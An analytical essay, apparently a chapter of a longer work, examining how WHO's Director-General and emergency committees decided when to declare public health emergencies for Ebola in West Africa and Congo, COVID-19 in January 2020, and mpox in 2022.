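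On 4 June Lucien Manga, a WHO scientist, wrote to Sylvie Briand, who ran the department for pandemic and epidemic diseases in Geneva. He said that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring a global emergency, and he asked for her advice. Briand replied that a declaration would not help fight the epidemic at that stage and that she regarded it as "a last resort". On 10 June Briand, her superior Keiji Fukuda and others sent a memo to Margaret Chan, the Director-General. They warned that cases might soon appear in Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau, but wrote that declaring an emergency, or even convening a committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act".

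Eleven days later Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity also called Doctors Without Borders, said that the epidemic was out of control and called for a massive deployment of resources. By the time health ministers ended an emergency meeting on 3 July, there had been more than 750 cases and 445 deaths, according to *Communiqué adopted at end of Ebola Virus Meeting 3 July 2014* (2014). In late July Chan raised the outbreak to grade 3. On 30 July Joanne Liu, MSF's international president, told Chan in Geneva that the epidemic was out of control. By Liu's account in the Associated Press's *Emails*, a shorter version of the AP report, Chan answered that she was "not that pessimistic".

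The committee met a week later, in two teleconferences over 6 and 7 August that lasted ten hours in total (WHO 2014). Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Nigeria took part in the opening session. The committee advised that the epidemic was a PHEIC, and Chan declared one on 8 August. The first meeting came 134 days after Guinea's notification, and 57 days after the memo advising Chan against a meeting.

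### The reasons staff wrote down

In advice quoted by Honigsbaum, Fukuda told Chan that a declaration might hamper cooperation between WHO and the affected countries, and that the outbreak was "a sub-regional public health issue". He had reason to worry about cooperation. WHO depended on these governments for access and data, and Guinea's health ministry was sharing figures only for confirmed cases and deaths. Formenty wrote in a trip report that the ministry wanted to reassure foreigners working in mining, which earns Guinea most of its foreign currency. When WHO published different numbers in June, the government criticised it publicly. A Guinean spokesman later denied that officials had tried to hide the scale of the outbreak.

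Staff also had in mind the hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, which fell in October that year. If Saudi Arabia had tightened its travel rules, the government of Guinea, a largely Muslim country, would have had to explain this to its people.

Briand made the most careful argument, that a PHEIC obliges WHO to issue recommendations, which could hurt the country "without helping public health". She later told AP that for a developing country a declaration was "sort of a death warrant". Later events partly supported her argument. After the declaration, more than 40 countries imposed travel or trade measures beyond WHO's recommendations, according to the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), which reviewed WHO's response. Bruce Aylward, who led that response, also doubted that an earlier alarm would have brought more help, since many governments had reacted to the declaration by restricting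 travel.

Lawrence Gostin, a professor of health law at Georgetown University, told AP that it was "perverse" to let politics interfere with a declaration. He argued that the three countries probably lost more through the delay, because trade and tourism suffer more the longer an epidemic grows. One epidemic is not enough to show whether he was right. But neighbouring countries were restricting travel and foreign mine workers were leaving before WHO declared an emergency, so the delay did not spare the three countries the harm it was partly meant to prevent.

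WHO rejected this account of its motives. A few days after the AP report, its spokeswoman, Margaret Harris, said that political considerations "did not play a role" and that AP had misinterpreted the documents, CTV News reported. Her statement is hard to reconcile with a memo that gave the likely reaction of governments as a reason not to hold a meeting. Chan declined AP's requests for an interview, so there is less evidence of her own reasons. In March 2015 she said that the first sign of a possible global emergency had come in late July 2014, when a dying man flew from Liberia to Nigeria. She had received the warning about Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau more than a month before his flight.

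### Did WHO simply misjudge the disease?

Mark Honigsbaum, a historian at Queen Mary University of London, puts more weight on what specialists believed about Ebola. The two dozen outbreaks before 2014 had infected about 2,200 people and tended to end once hospitals enforced basic hygiene. In May 2014 David Heymann, who had worked on several of them, told a meeting in London that the virus was "too virulent to sustain its transmission". Pierre Rollin, of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, returned from Guinea that month believing cases had peaked. Honigsbaum argues that experts had come to see Ebola as a neglected tropical disease and no longer as a global threat. He contrasts it with polio, which Chan declared a PHEIC that May, when its spread threatened a global eradication programme.

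Honigsbaum's explanation fits April and May well. It also weakens any claim that an early committee would have recommended a declaration, because a committee meeting in mid-May would probably have included people who shared Heymann and Rollin's view.

The explanation that staff expected the outbreak to burn out fits June less well. Their memo shows that they expected further spread and objected to the signal that a meeting would send. If they had simply expected the outbreak to end, they could have let a committee look at the figures and say that there was no emergency, without worrying about how governments would take the meeting.

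A meeting would not have been unusual either. The MERS committee had been meeting since July 2013 without ever advising a declaration, and the polio committee had met in April 2014. In *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations*, David Fidler (2015), an American specialist in international health law, uses these precedents to argue that Chan could have convened a committee on Ebola well before August without committing herself to a PHEIC. By July 2015 she had convened the MERS committee nine times, and he thinks its meetings kept the disease on governments' agendas and gave them useful guidance. Fidler recommended a meeting because it is itself a mild form of alarm, and Chan's staff advised against one for the same reason.

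### What the two panels of 2015 said

WHO's Executive Board asked for an outside assessment in January 2015, and Chan appointed the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, chaired by Barbara Stocking, a former head of the charity Oxfam GB. Although Chan had chosen its members, the panel found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration. It also wrote that such decisions call for independence and courage from the Director-General and the Secretariat, which had been absent in the early months.

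The panel also blamed the delay on poor surveillance, governments that at first denied the extent of the outbreak, conflicting case definitions, and other countries that had seen only small Ebola outbreaks and ignored the warnings. Within WHO, it blamed a reluctance to challenge governments and the criticism WHO had received for declaring a PHEIC over H1N1. If the panel was right about H1N1, criticism of a declaration that many people thought unnecessary helped delay a necessary one five years later.

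Senior leaders had at least one clear warning two months before the declaration. The memo of 10 June went to Chan herself, and Fukuda, one of her assistant directors-general, helped write it. It advised against convening a committee. The panel was more cautious than this evidence warrants, writing that the warnings of experienced staff either did not reach senior leaders or did not strike them as significant.

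Fidler faulted the panel for concentrating on the declaration and never asking why Chan had not convened a committee earlier. His criticism is slightly overstated, because the panel did recommend convening a committee earlier in a crisis. But it tied that change to a proposed new alert level below the PHEIC, although the existing rules already allowed Chan to convene one.

The Harvard Global Health Institute and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine set up a separate panel of 19 experts, including Fidler, Gostin and Heymann. One member, Ashish Jha of Harvard, called WHO's delay in sounding the alarm "the most egregious failure", according to Harvard Gazette's *An indictment of Ebola response* (2015). The panel's report, *Will Ebola change the game?* (Moon, Sridhar and colleagues, 2015), recommended a transparent and "politically protected" standing committee with the power to declare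 emergencies itself. The Director-General would no longer choose when experts met or whether to follow their advice. Events in Congo soon gave reason to doubt that the committee should have the power to declare.

### Eastern Congo: three refusals and a declaration

On 1 August 2018, the Democratic Republic of the Congo notified WHO of an Ebola outbreak in its east, where armed groups were fighting and people constantly crossed into Uganda and Rwanda. The Director-General was now Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, a former Ethiopian health minister. This time WHO had a vaccine, though it was still unlicensed. WHO convened a committee within three months.

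When the committee met on 17 October 2018, there were 216 confirmed cases and 139 deaths, according to Medical Brief, a South African news service for doctors. The committee advised against a PHEIC. It gave the same advice on 12 April 2019, while expressing deep concern about rising transmission and the danger to neighbouring countries. WHO published the April conclusions as *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2019), a title it also used for the next two meetings.

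In the second week of June, Uganda found its first cases, in people who had crossed the border with the virus. Tedros reconvened the committee on 14 June. By then the outbreak had reached 2,108 cases and 1,411 deaths. WHO had received $43.6 million of the $98 million it needed for February to July and had cut back its preparations in neighbouring countries for lack of money. The committee again advised against a declaration, and Tedros accepted its advice the same evening.

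In mid-July, health officials confirmed a case in Goma, a city of more than a million people on the border with Rwanda that has an airport. The committee met on 17 July and this time advised that the outbreak was a PHEIC. Tedros declared one that day, almost a year after Congo's notification. The PHEIC lasted until 26 June 2020, according to WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*.

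### Testing the June decision against the definition

The June decision is the hardest to defend. In the WHO statement of 14 June, the committee accepted that the outbreak was an extraordinary event and that the cases in Uganda were international spread of disease. The only Article 1 condition still in dispute was whether the event might "potentially require a coordinated international response". The committee concluded that the outbreak did not meet all the criteria because formal temporary recommendations would not improve the response already under way.

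The definition concerns whether an event may need a coordinated international response, but the committee considered what a declaration would add. An event can still need such a response after one has begun, and the committee's own statement contains ample evidence of that need. The members had heard from a United Nations coordinator for the Ebola response, urged countries at risk to prepare better for cases from abroad, and told the international community to "step up funding". These seem to be the elements of a coordinated international response.

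WHO's lawyers had briefed the members on the criteria. The published summary of that briefing describes an event that "requires" a coordinated response, leaving out the Regulations' word "potentially". This may only be loose drafting, but if members heard the stricter version, they would have been working to a higher standard than the Regulations set.

The committee also described the outbreak as an emergency in Congo and "the region", and said the risk to countries outside it was low. But the definition refers to a risk to "other States", which include Uganda, so an outbreak can be of international concern without threatening Europe or America.

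The committee's worry that a declaration could do harm lay behind its formal conclusion. Members had "extensively debated" how a declaration would affect the response and what unintended consequences it might have. Preben Aavitsland, a Norwegian epidemiologist and the acting chair, told reporters afterwards that the committee saw little to gain from a declaration and much to lose, since governments might respond by restricting travel and trade. He gave no details of the concerns that Congolese and Ugandan officials had raised with the committee.

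The committee considered the possible harms of a declaration but not its possible benefits. When a reporter asked why it would not advise a declaration that might bring in the missing money, Aavitsland answered that a declaration should follow the criteria in the Regulations, and that using one to raise funds would be "a misuse of the instrument", according to the transcript of WHO's *Emergency Committee press conference* (2019). By that reasoning, the possible harms of a declaration should not be a reason to withhold one either.

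The Regulations do give some support to the committee's approach. Article 12(4) lists five matters that the Director-General must consider, including an assessment of "the risk of interference with international traffic", which could be read as permission to weigh the border closures that a declaration might provoke. The Regulations are also meant to avoid unnecessary interference with travel and trade, so a Director-General who ignored possible closures would be neglecting part of the job.

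The other provisions point the other way. In the decision instrument in Annex 2, which the Director-General must also consider under Article 12(4), a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions counts towards notifying an event because it is a sign that the event is serious. The Regulations deal with the drawbacks of WHO's own action later, when the Director-General chooses temporary recommendations. After the June 2019 meeting, he advised against any restrictions without declaring a PHEIC. He could have declared one and recommended that no country close its borders. On balance, the better reading is that the danger of overreaction should influence what WHO recommends but should not decide whether an emergency exists.

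### The committee's defenders and critics

Johan Giesecke, a Swedish epidemiologist, replied to the critics in *The Lancet* on behalf of a group that advises WHO on infectious hazards. KFF's *Opinion Piece Clarifies Role Of Public Health Emergency Of International Concern Designation* reproduces the opening of his article. He wanted to clarify the purpose of declaring a public health emergency of international concern, and stressed that the decision lies with the Director-General.

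The committee's decision is easier to defend on practical grounds than on legal ones. WHO was already running a large response, with a vaccine that had not been available in 2014. New cases had fallen over the five weeks before the June meeting. The members also knew how governments had behaved after the West African declaration. If a country closes its official border posts, traders who depend on the crossing may use paths where nobody checks them for fever, and the virus can spread undetected. A doctor on the committee could reasonably have feared that a declaration would lead to more deaths.

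But the threat of restrictions is always present, so it would be an argument against almost any declaration over a poor country that lives by trade, at almost any stage of an outbreak. The countries with the weakest health systems would then get the alarm last. The committee was also relying on a prediction about how governments would behave, and experts in virology and outbreak control have no special authority on that subject.

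Critics had been saying for months that the outbreak qualified. On the day of the June decision, PBS's *Ebola outbreak in Congo is not yet a global emergency, UN says* (2019) reported that some experts thought it had met the criteria long before. According to Medical Brief, the South African bioethicist Keymanthri Moodley and others later wrote in *The Lancet* that the process of declaring an emergency often appears "more political than technical", and cited the four meetings it took to declare the Congo outbreak an emergency.

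The criteria also do not easily explain why the committee changed its mind in July. Goma's size, airport and position on the border made wider spread more likely. But Goma is in Congo, and the committee had already considered cases in another country in June. PAHO's *Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2019) quotes Tedros as saying, when he declared the emergency, that it was "time for the world to take notice and redouble our efforts". That sounds like a declaration made to attract help, though less than five weeks earlier the acting chair had called declaring an emergency for money a misuse.

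The published record does not show how close the June decision was. Aavitsland told a reporter that the committee takes no votes and had "agreed collectively" on its statement. In that statement, the committee reported only that members had expressed "differing views". It is therefore unclear whether most members changed their minds in July or only a few did.

### Who caused each delay?

The committee was not to blame for the delay in West Africa. From June onwards, Chan was chiefly responsible, along with the staff who advised her. Before June the blame is more widely shared, because recorded cases were falling and many specialists outside WHO also thought the worst was over.

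In Congo the committee was the main cause of the delay, but Tedros shares the responsibility. He told reporters in June that the committee "has decided for a third time" that there was no emergency, but he could have declared a PHEIC against its advice on any of the three occasions. He also let almost six months pass between the October and April meetings while the outbreak grew, though no rule required him to call the committee back sooner.

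The two delays also left different public records. Each time the committee advised against a declaration for Congo, WHO published its reasons within hours, and critics could attack them the same evening. Chan never had to publish a reason for not declaring an emergency in June or July 2014, because she had not convened a committee. The public learned why only when AP obtained the emails the following year. According to a legal commentary on Völkerrechtsblog, it is unclear whether the Director-General needs a committee to decide against declaring a PHEIC, but in practice a Director-General can refuse by not convening one.

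To speed up convening, the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel proposed set timelines for decisions and a list of experts whom WHO had cleared in advance. A deadline would have helped in June 2014, as long as something other than the Director-General's judgment started the countdown. The standing committee that Moon and colleagues proposed would have gone further, because its members would not have needed an invitation to meet. They might have met in early June, when staff in Africa were already asking for a declaration.

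The other half of that proposal, giving the committee the power to declare, would not have helped Congo. Under the current Regulations, Tedros could have overruled the committee in June 2019, but nobody could have if the committee had held the power itself. Moon and colleagues wanted to protect the committee from political pressure, but the June members seem to have weighed the economic and diplomatic consequences on their own initiative. It would probably be safer to let experts or a neighbouring country at risk force a meeting, but leave the decision to an accountable official.

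The 2024 amendments left the Director-General with the power to convene a committee and the power to declare an emergency. In May 2026, during another Ebola epidemic, Tedros this time declared the emergency before he convened a committee.

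## What happened when the COVID-19 committee was divided in January 2020?

The Ebola committee of June 2019 reported "differing views" but still gave Tedros a single answer. When his advisers met on 22 and 23 January 2020 to discuss a new coronavirus spreading from Wuhan, China, they split evenly, and Tedros did not declare an emergency. They met again on 30 January and advised almost unanimously that the outbreak was a PHEIC, and he declared one that evening. By then the disease, later named COVID-19, had reached 18 countries outside China.

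### The three weeks before the first meeting

WHO learned of the outbreak in three ways on 31 December 2019, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), the main report of a review requested by WHO's member countries. Taiwan's disease control agency emailed WHO to ask about media reports. An alert on ProMED, a website that collects news of outbreaks, reached WHO's surveillance system. WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin from Wuhan's health commission about 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown origin. None of these was a formal notification from the Chinese government.

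On 3 January WHO asked China for verification, a power it had gained in the 2005 revision, and Chinese officials reported 44 cases that day. WHO alerted all governments on 5 January. A laboratory in Wuhan had sequenced almost the whole genome of the virus on 2 January, but no sequence became public until 11 January. In Fortune's *China significantly delayed releasing coronavirus info* (2020), Associated Press reporters contrasted WHO's public praise that month for China's speed with China's delays in releasing information.

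Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January. On 19 January WHO's regional office reported evidence of limited spread between people, and the next day Chinese experts confirmed this spread on national television and said health workers were among the infected. Tedros convened the committee on 19 January, according to its chair, Didier Houssin, a French professor of medicine. No rule set a deadline for doing so. In an interim report quoted by The Journal (2021), an Irish news site, the Independent Panel wrote that it was "not clear" why the committee had not met earlier. The most likely explanation is that WHO was waiting for proof that the virus passed between people.

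### What the members knew at each meeting

The table combines WHO's two statements on the meetings with what its officials told reporters. The 23 January figure for cases abroad is the one Tedros announced that evening.

| | 22 January | 23 January | 30 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases in China | 291 in the data presented | 557, with 17 deaths | 7,711, with 170 deaths |
| Cases elsewhere | In Japan, Thailand and South Korea | 9 in six countries | 83 in 18 countries |
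| Spread between people | Among close contacts and in health care | Fourth-generation cases in Wuhan, second-generation cases elsewhere in China | Also in three countries outside China |
| Committee's view | Evenly split | Still divided | Almost unanimous for a PHEIC |

The generations in the table are successive links in a chain of infection. A long chain suggests that the virus can keep spreading among people without new infections from animals. On 22 January Michael Ryan, WHO's head of emergencies, told reporters that WHO had not confirmed any third- or fourth-generation cases. The next day Chinese officials reported fourth-generation cases to the committee.

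WHO's (2020) statement on the two January meetings also included a preliminary estimate that each infected person passed the virus to between 1.4 and 2.5 others. An outbreak grows while that number is above one. A quarter of confirmed cases were severe. WHO put the share who had died at 4 per cent, although 17 deaths among 557 cases is 3 per cent.

Within a day the members had received much of the missing evidence on transmission, but it did not end their disagreement. By 30 January the virus was also spreading between people outside China. That evening Tedros announced 98 cases abroad and spread between people in four countries, up from the three reported earlier.

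### Why half the committee wanted to wait

At the press conference on 22 January, a reporter from *Science* asked what was holding the committee back, since the outbreak seemed to meet the conditions Ryan had just listed. Houssin answered that the information on severity and transmissibility was "a little too unprecise". According to Rev's *World Health Organization Coronavirus Update Transcript* (2020), he added that the fatality rate looked much lower than those of SARS and MERS, and that the committee wanted to know more about it before deciding whether the outbreak was a major threat.

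The next day he gave other reasons, according to a Japanese report carried by Kazinform, Kazakhstan's news agency. He noted that few cases had appeared outside China and that the Chinese authorities were taking preventive measures, including the lockdown of Wuhan. Several members thought it too early to declare a PHEIC "given its restrictive and binary nature", according to WHO's statement.

The argument about severity is the best of these. Ryan pointed out on 23 January that the fatality rate could fall as doctors found more mild cases or rise as patients already in hospital died. But Article 1 does not make severity a condition of a PHEIC. Severity matters only indirectly, through the word "extraordinary" and the first question in the decision instrument.

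The small number of cases abroad is a weaker reason, because the definition requires a risk to other countries, and travellers had already carried the virus to several of them. The lockdown could support either side. It might have contained the outbreak, but the government evidently considered the situation extraordinary if it closed off a city of some eleven million people.

Ryan may also have encouraged members to consider what a declaration would add, as the Ebola committee had done in 2019. He told reporters that one should ask whether countries were already taking the necessary measures and whether further temporary recommendations were needed. He described these recommendations as "more binding" in international law, although the Regulations define them as non-binding.

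WHO's statement gave the reasons of the committee members who thought a declaration too early, but WHO did not publish the arguments of those who favoured one. Outside experts argued for a declaration the same day. In Georgetown University Medical Center's *Georgetown Global Health Experts Weigh in on WHO Decision* (2020), three of the university's specialists, including Gostin, disagreed with the decision. Stephen Griffin, a scientist at the University of Leeds, was also surprised. He told the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to WHO decision* that the virus seemed to spread about as readily as SARS, had reached a fourth generation of transmission, and caused a high proportion of severe cases. Committee members who favoured a declaration may have made similar points, but there is no public record of it.

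### What Tedros could have done on 23 January

If Tedros had concluded that evening that the outbreak was a PHEIC, he would first have had to consult China. If China had agreed, he could have declared the emergency the same night. Even on the strict reading of Article 12, he had already heard the committee's advice and was free to weigh it against the rest of the evidence.

If China had objected, he would have had to wait up to 48 hours and then follow the Article 49 procedure. That might have required a third meeting, but the committee had just met by teleconference on two consecutive days and could have met again quickly. He could probably have declared an emergency by about 26 January, even with China and half his advisers opposed.

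Houssin described the law differently in spring 2020, when he told Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, that the Director-General cannot declare an emergency alone and must base the decision on the committee's advice. But WHO wrote in both of its January statements that the Director-General "makes the final decision", and in 2022 Tedros declared an emergency over mpox without the committee's support.

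His public explanation in January was short. On 22 January he said he needed more information. On 23 January, in UNifeed's *WHO / CORONAVIRUS UPDATE* (2020), he announced that he was not declaring a PHEIC and immediately added that the committee was divided. He called the outbreak "an emergency in China" but not yet a global one.

Other considerations probably mattered as well. No Director-General had yet declared an emergency without a committee's support, and a declaration backed by only half the members would have been easy to attack. WHO also depended on China for data and for permission to send experts. Tedros flew to Beijing and met President Xi Jinping on 28 January. When an Associated Press reporter asked why he had needed to go if China was being so transparent, he answered that first-hand information was important and that he had come back "so impressed". When he announced the PHEIC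 on 30 January, he said twice that it was "not a vote of no confidence in China" (Rev, *Transcript*, 2020). This suggests that he had worried about how China would react to a declaration, but not that this worry was the deciding factor a week earlier.

Donald Trump's administration accused Tedros of being too deferential to China. The Independent Panel did not specifically blame Tedros or China, which Gostin thought was a weakness of its report, according to the Cyprus Mail (2021).

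The delay from 22 to 23 January is easy to defend because Tedros used it to get new data, but the following week is harder to defend. The committee had offered to return in about ten days "or earlier", leaving the timing to him. By the time it met again, China's confirmed cases had risen nearly fourteenfold, though part of that rise came from doctors finding and testing people who were already ill.

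### A yes-or-no question and an even split

A reporter asked Houssin on 22 January whether the members had voted, and he replied that the split was "50, 50, even". In his later interview he explained that the committee works by consensus and that the consensus had been that it was a little early for a PHEIC. The public answer was therefore "no", although the members were evenly divided.

The members had to agree in order to advise a declaration, and if they didn't, the result was advice against one. Nothing in the Regulations requires this. Advising a declaration when the members are divided would be at least as reasonable, because the definition concerns a "risk" to other countries that may "potentially" call for coordination. If half of a group of specialists believe that such a risk exists, it is hard to be confident that it doesn't. Some of the other half may have accepted the risk but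 doubted that the label was useful, though WHO published too little to tell.

The members also agreed on more than their answers to the question showed. They all thought the situation was urgent. On 23 January they warned that cases could appear in any country, and told all countries to prepare to find and isolate patients and trace their contacts. Their advice a week later was much the same. Houssin said afterwards that the first set of recommendations had foreshadowed the declaration. But a health minister who read only the headlines on 23 January would have learned that there was no global emergency.

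As a remedy, the committee proposed an intermediate level of alert on 23 January and again on 30 January, when it asked for a way to introduce one without renegotiating the Regulations. Tedros liked the idea. At a briefing on 29 January, he said he wanted a three-phase system like a traffic light, according to investingLive's notes for traders, *World Health Organization press briefing*.

An amber alert would have given the divided members something to agree on. It might also have made delay more comfortable, because the committee would have had less reason to settle the harder question of whether to choose red. Governments probably would not have done much in response to amber, since most did little when WHO declared a full emergency a week later.

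Publishing the disagreement would be simpler. Each member could estimate the chance that the outbreak would meet the criteria within two weeks, and WHO could publish the range of estimates with the main reasons on each side. In 2021, the Review Committee that examined how the Regulations had worked during COVID-19 moved partly in this direction. The committee, chaired by Lothar Wieler, then head of Germany's public health institute, recommended that Emergency Committee members should not have to reach a consensus and that their report should record differing views. For events that fell short of a PHEIC but needed urgent action, it proposed a new World Alert and Response Notice, which would tell countries what to do.

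### Eight days, then a month

The Independent Panel, which Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, chaired with Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by 22 January. Its reasoning is a little loose, because just before this conclusion it lists the four questions of the decision instrument, which determine only whether a government must notify WHO.

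The conclusion also holds under the proper definition, because the virus was new, it was spreading between people, and infected travellers had taken it to three other countries.

The Panel criticized WHO's advice as well as the date of the declaration. Before there was firm evidence that the virus spread between people, WHO warned that it might and advised health workers on how to protect themselves. The Panel thought WHO could also have told countries to assume that the virus was spreading this way. This would have followed the precautionary principle, under which officials act against a serious danger before they have proof of it. The Panel wanted future PHEIC declarations to be based on this principle "where warranted, as in the case of respiratory infections".

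With a respiratory virus, the case for precaution is mostly about timing, because officials can cancel an unnecessary alarm after two weeks of better data but can't undo two weeks of undetected spread. False alarms also do harm, as the arguments over H1N1 showed, and governments might stop listening to a Director-General who raised several in a row. The Panel also asked for "clear, objective and published criteria", which would be hard to combine with precaution. A set number of countries with local spread would be an objective criterion, but officials would have to wait until the outbreak met it. A precautionary criterion would instead have to describe the kind of pathogen, for example any new respiratory virus that has infected several people with no known animal source.

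The two reviews of 2021 disagreed about what was mainly at fault. The Independent Panel called the Regulations "a conservative instrument" that held back rapid action. Wieler's committee thought the rules were mostly sound and that governments had failed to carry them out.

The weeks before and after the declaration support both views. *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), a companion to the main report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, shows that the first countries to respond did not wait for a PHEIC. Thailand opened its emergency operations centre by 4 January, Viet Nam ordered an action plan on 16 January, and Singapore set up a task force of several ministries on 22 January. These countries were a small minority. On 30 January the committee wrote that it was "still possible to interrupt virus spread" if countries acted strongly, but most did not.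 The United States declared a public health emergency under its own law the next day, but did not declare a national emergency until 13 March.

The Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". It thought that most governments had not understood the threat, and that waiting seemed less burdensome to them than acting while the consequences were uncertain. Clark told reporters that WHO could have declared an emergency on 22 January, but that given how little countries did, "we might still have ended up" in the same position (Medical Xpress, 2021).

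She was probably right about most countries. The committee's split delayed the PHEIC by eight days, and another 41 days passed before WHO first used the word "pandemic". The delay may have mattered more to the few governments that were ready to act on a PHEIC, but the Panel did not identify any of them.

The way WHO presented the PHEIC may have contributed to the inaction. Tedros spent much of his announcement praising China and described the number of cases elsewhere as relatively small. The first of his seven recommendations was that there was no reason to interfere unnecessarily with travel and trade. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020) included the committee's advice to detect, isolate and trace, but a minister could easily have concluded from the speech that the outbreak was China's problem and China was dealing with it.

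### Why "pandemic" worked better

On 11 March 2020, when there were about 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries, Tedros said that COVID-19 could "be characterized as a pandemic". The Regulations did not use or define the word at the time, so using it created no new duties for governments or powers for WHO. Tedros did not need a committee's advice to say it, and the committee did not meet between 30 January and 30 April, according to WHO's question-and-answer page *COVID-19*.

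Yet many governments acted within days. *How Will COVID-19 Impact on the Governance of Global Health*, a study of experts' early reactions to the pandemic, credits the announcement with influencing states of alarm in most European countries. *Canada’s response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic* cites International Organization for Migration figures showing that 174 countries, territories and areas had imposed travel restrictions by 23 March. A priest in São Paulo told the Independent Panel's researchers that after the announcement "we understood what it was and that it would arrive here".

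The effect of the word "pandemic" is difficult to separate from that of the epidemic. Italy imposed strict national measures on 10 March, the day before the announcement. Hospitals in many countries were already filling, and the Panel treats local outbreaks and the announcement together as what finally moved governments. The word probably mattered most in places that had few cases but were about to get more.

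People thought they knew what a pandemic was, but few outside public health knew what a "public health emergency of international concern" (PHEIC) meant. The abbreviation was no clearer. Rev's transcript of the press conference on 22 January has "a fake" where the *Science* reporter evidently said "a PHEIC". The Panel found that governments had not understood that a PHEIC was the highest alert WHO could issue.

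A familiar word also has drawbacks. "Pandemic" moved governments in 2020 and caused so much anger over H1N1 because people responded to what they associated with the word, not to WHO's definition. An alarm needs a name that the public understands, but WHO also has to say how serious the danger is and what governments should do that day. The Panel asked for part of this when it recommended that WHO issue clear guidance on who should do what on the same day as any future PHEIC. In 2024 governments added the new term "pandemic emergency" to the Regulations.

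### Ending the emergency in May 2023

In January 2023 the committee advised Tedros to keep the PHEIC in place, though it thought the pandemic was probably at a point of transition. At its fifteenth meeting, on 4 May 2023, the members pointed to falling deaths, fewer hospital and intensive care admissions, and high population immunity. They accepted that the virus might still change unpredictably, but advised that it was time to manage COVID-19 as a long-term problem. Tedros agreed and ended the PHEIC the next day.

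This time the members reached a conclusion despite the uncertainty about future variants, and they had an alternative to offer countries. Tedros said he would convene a Review Committee to advise on standing recommendations, which last longer and which no Director-General had used before. He issued them in August 2023.

WHO's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (2026) gives May 2023 as the end of the PHEIC and adds that people still feel the effects of the disease. The Regulations gave Tedros a procedure for ending the PHEIC but none for ending the "pandemic" he had announced outside them, so on 5 May 2023 he had to explain in his own words that the emergency was over but COVID-19 remained a threat to global health.

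## What happened when the Director-General overruled the committee on mpox?

When his committee on COVID-19 split evenly in January 2020, Tedros did not declare an emergency. On 23 July 2022 he declared one over mpox, although nine committee members opposed it and six supported it. Mpox, which WHO then called monkeypox, is a viral disease related to smallpox. It usually causes fever and a painful rash, and it had infected people in central and western Africa for decades. In May 2022 doctors began finding it in countries that had never reported it, mostly among men who have sex with men.

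### The first meeting

When the committee first met, on 23 June, WHO had counted 3,040 cases and one death in 47 countries since the start of May. According to WHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022), the members agreed "by consensus" to advise that the outbreak was not a PHEIC, although "a few Members" disagreed. Tedros accepted the advice. He later told reporters that 11 members had opposed a declaration and three had favoured one.

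The members unanimously acknowledged the outbreak's "emergency nature", much as the COVID-19 committee had agreed that the situation in January 2020 was urgent. But case numbers seemed to be levelling off in some of the countries affected first, and officials had not had time to find out whether their measures were working.

The members also listed developments that should prompt a new assessment, including faster growth over the next 21 days, spread to more countries, cases among sex workers, more cases in children or pregnant women, and more severe illness. Reviewers of the COVID-19 response had asked for clear, published criteria, and this list partly met that request. But it included no numerical thresholds, and any of these developments would lead only to another meeting.

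Gostin, the Georgetown law professor, told the development news site Devex (2022) in early July that he would rather the committee "overreacted than under-reacted".

### What the members argued in July

Tedros reconvened the committee on 21 July, and 15 of its 16 members met for seven hours. By then WHO had counted 14,533 cases in 72 countries and five deaths, three in Nigeria and two in the Central African Republic. WHO's staff still rated the risk as moderate worldwide and high in Europe, as they had in June. Going through their own list, the members found two significant changes. More countries had reported their first cases, and cases had risen in parts of West and Central Africa.

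WHO published both sides' arguments this time, which it had not done in January 2020. The members who wanted a declaration started from Article 1 and said that the outbreak met all three conditions. In the published arguments, the members who opposed a declaration did not directly claim that any condition was unmet. The first half of their case was that the epidemic was limited, with mild illness, most cases in 12 countries, and no sign of exponential growth in any of them. Those points could support an argument that the event was not "extraordinary", but that would have been hard to defend when the virus had suddenly appeared in dozens of new countries. The second half was about the harm a declaration might do, which had also dominated the Ebola committee's discussion in June 2019.

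Both sides agreed that the outbreak was mostly confined to men who have sex with men. Four of the five countries that reported to the meeting said that 99 per cent of their cases were in this group, and models suggested that the virus could sustain itself there but not outside it. Opponents of a declaration concluded that targeted measures could end the outbreak. Supporters pointed to cases in children and pregnant women and expected further waves as the virus reached other groups. Some of them compared the outbreak to the early years of HIV. The concentration of cases is a good reason to aim the response at the people most at risk, but a disease can be a PHEIC without threatening everyone.

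Stigma was the hardest issue. Mpox can leave visible marks, and in a country where homosexuality is a crime, a declaration linking the disease to gay men might discourage them from seeking care. Supporters of a declaration replied that governments should fight stigma rather than let it prevent one, and cited LGBTI leaders in several countries who wanted WHO to use every tool it had. Nobody on the committee could know whether the harm from stigma would outweigh the benefits of a declaration, and the answer probably differed between Madrid and a city where patients risked arrest.

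The members also disagreed about vaccines. Opponents expected a declaration to create demand among people at little risk, while supporters hoped it would help poorer countries get a fair share. Tim Nguyen, a WHO official, told reporters that about 16.4 million doses of the main vaccine existed in bulk, but only about a million had reached the vial-filling stage. According to Nguyen, roughly half of the countries with cases had secured access to it. With so little vaccine ready, someone had to say who should get it first, and a PHEIC lets the Director-General do so through temporary recommendations. Tedros used his to advise countries to consider vaccinating contacts of patients and people at high risk.

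Supporters also warned that the virus might establish itself permanently in people around the world, because immunity to this family of viruses had declined since smallpox was eradicated. This was probably their best argument for acting quickly, because an official can withdraw an unnecessary declaration but may not be able to eliminate a virus once it has become a common sexually transmitted infection.

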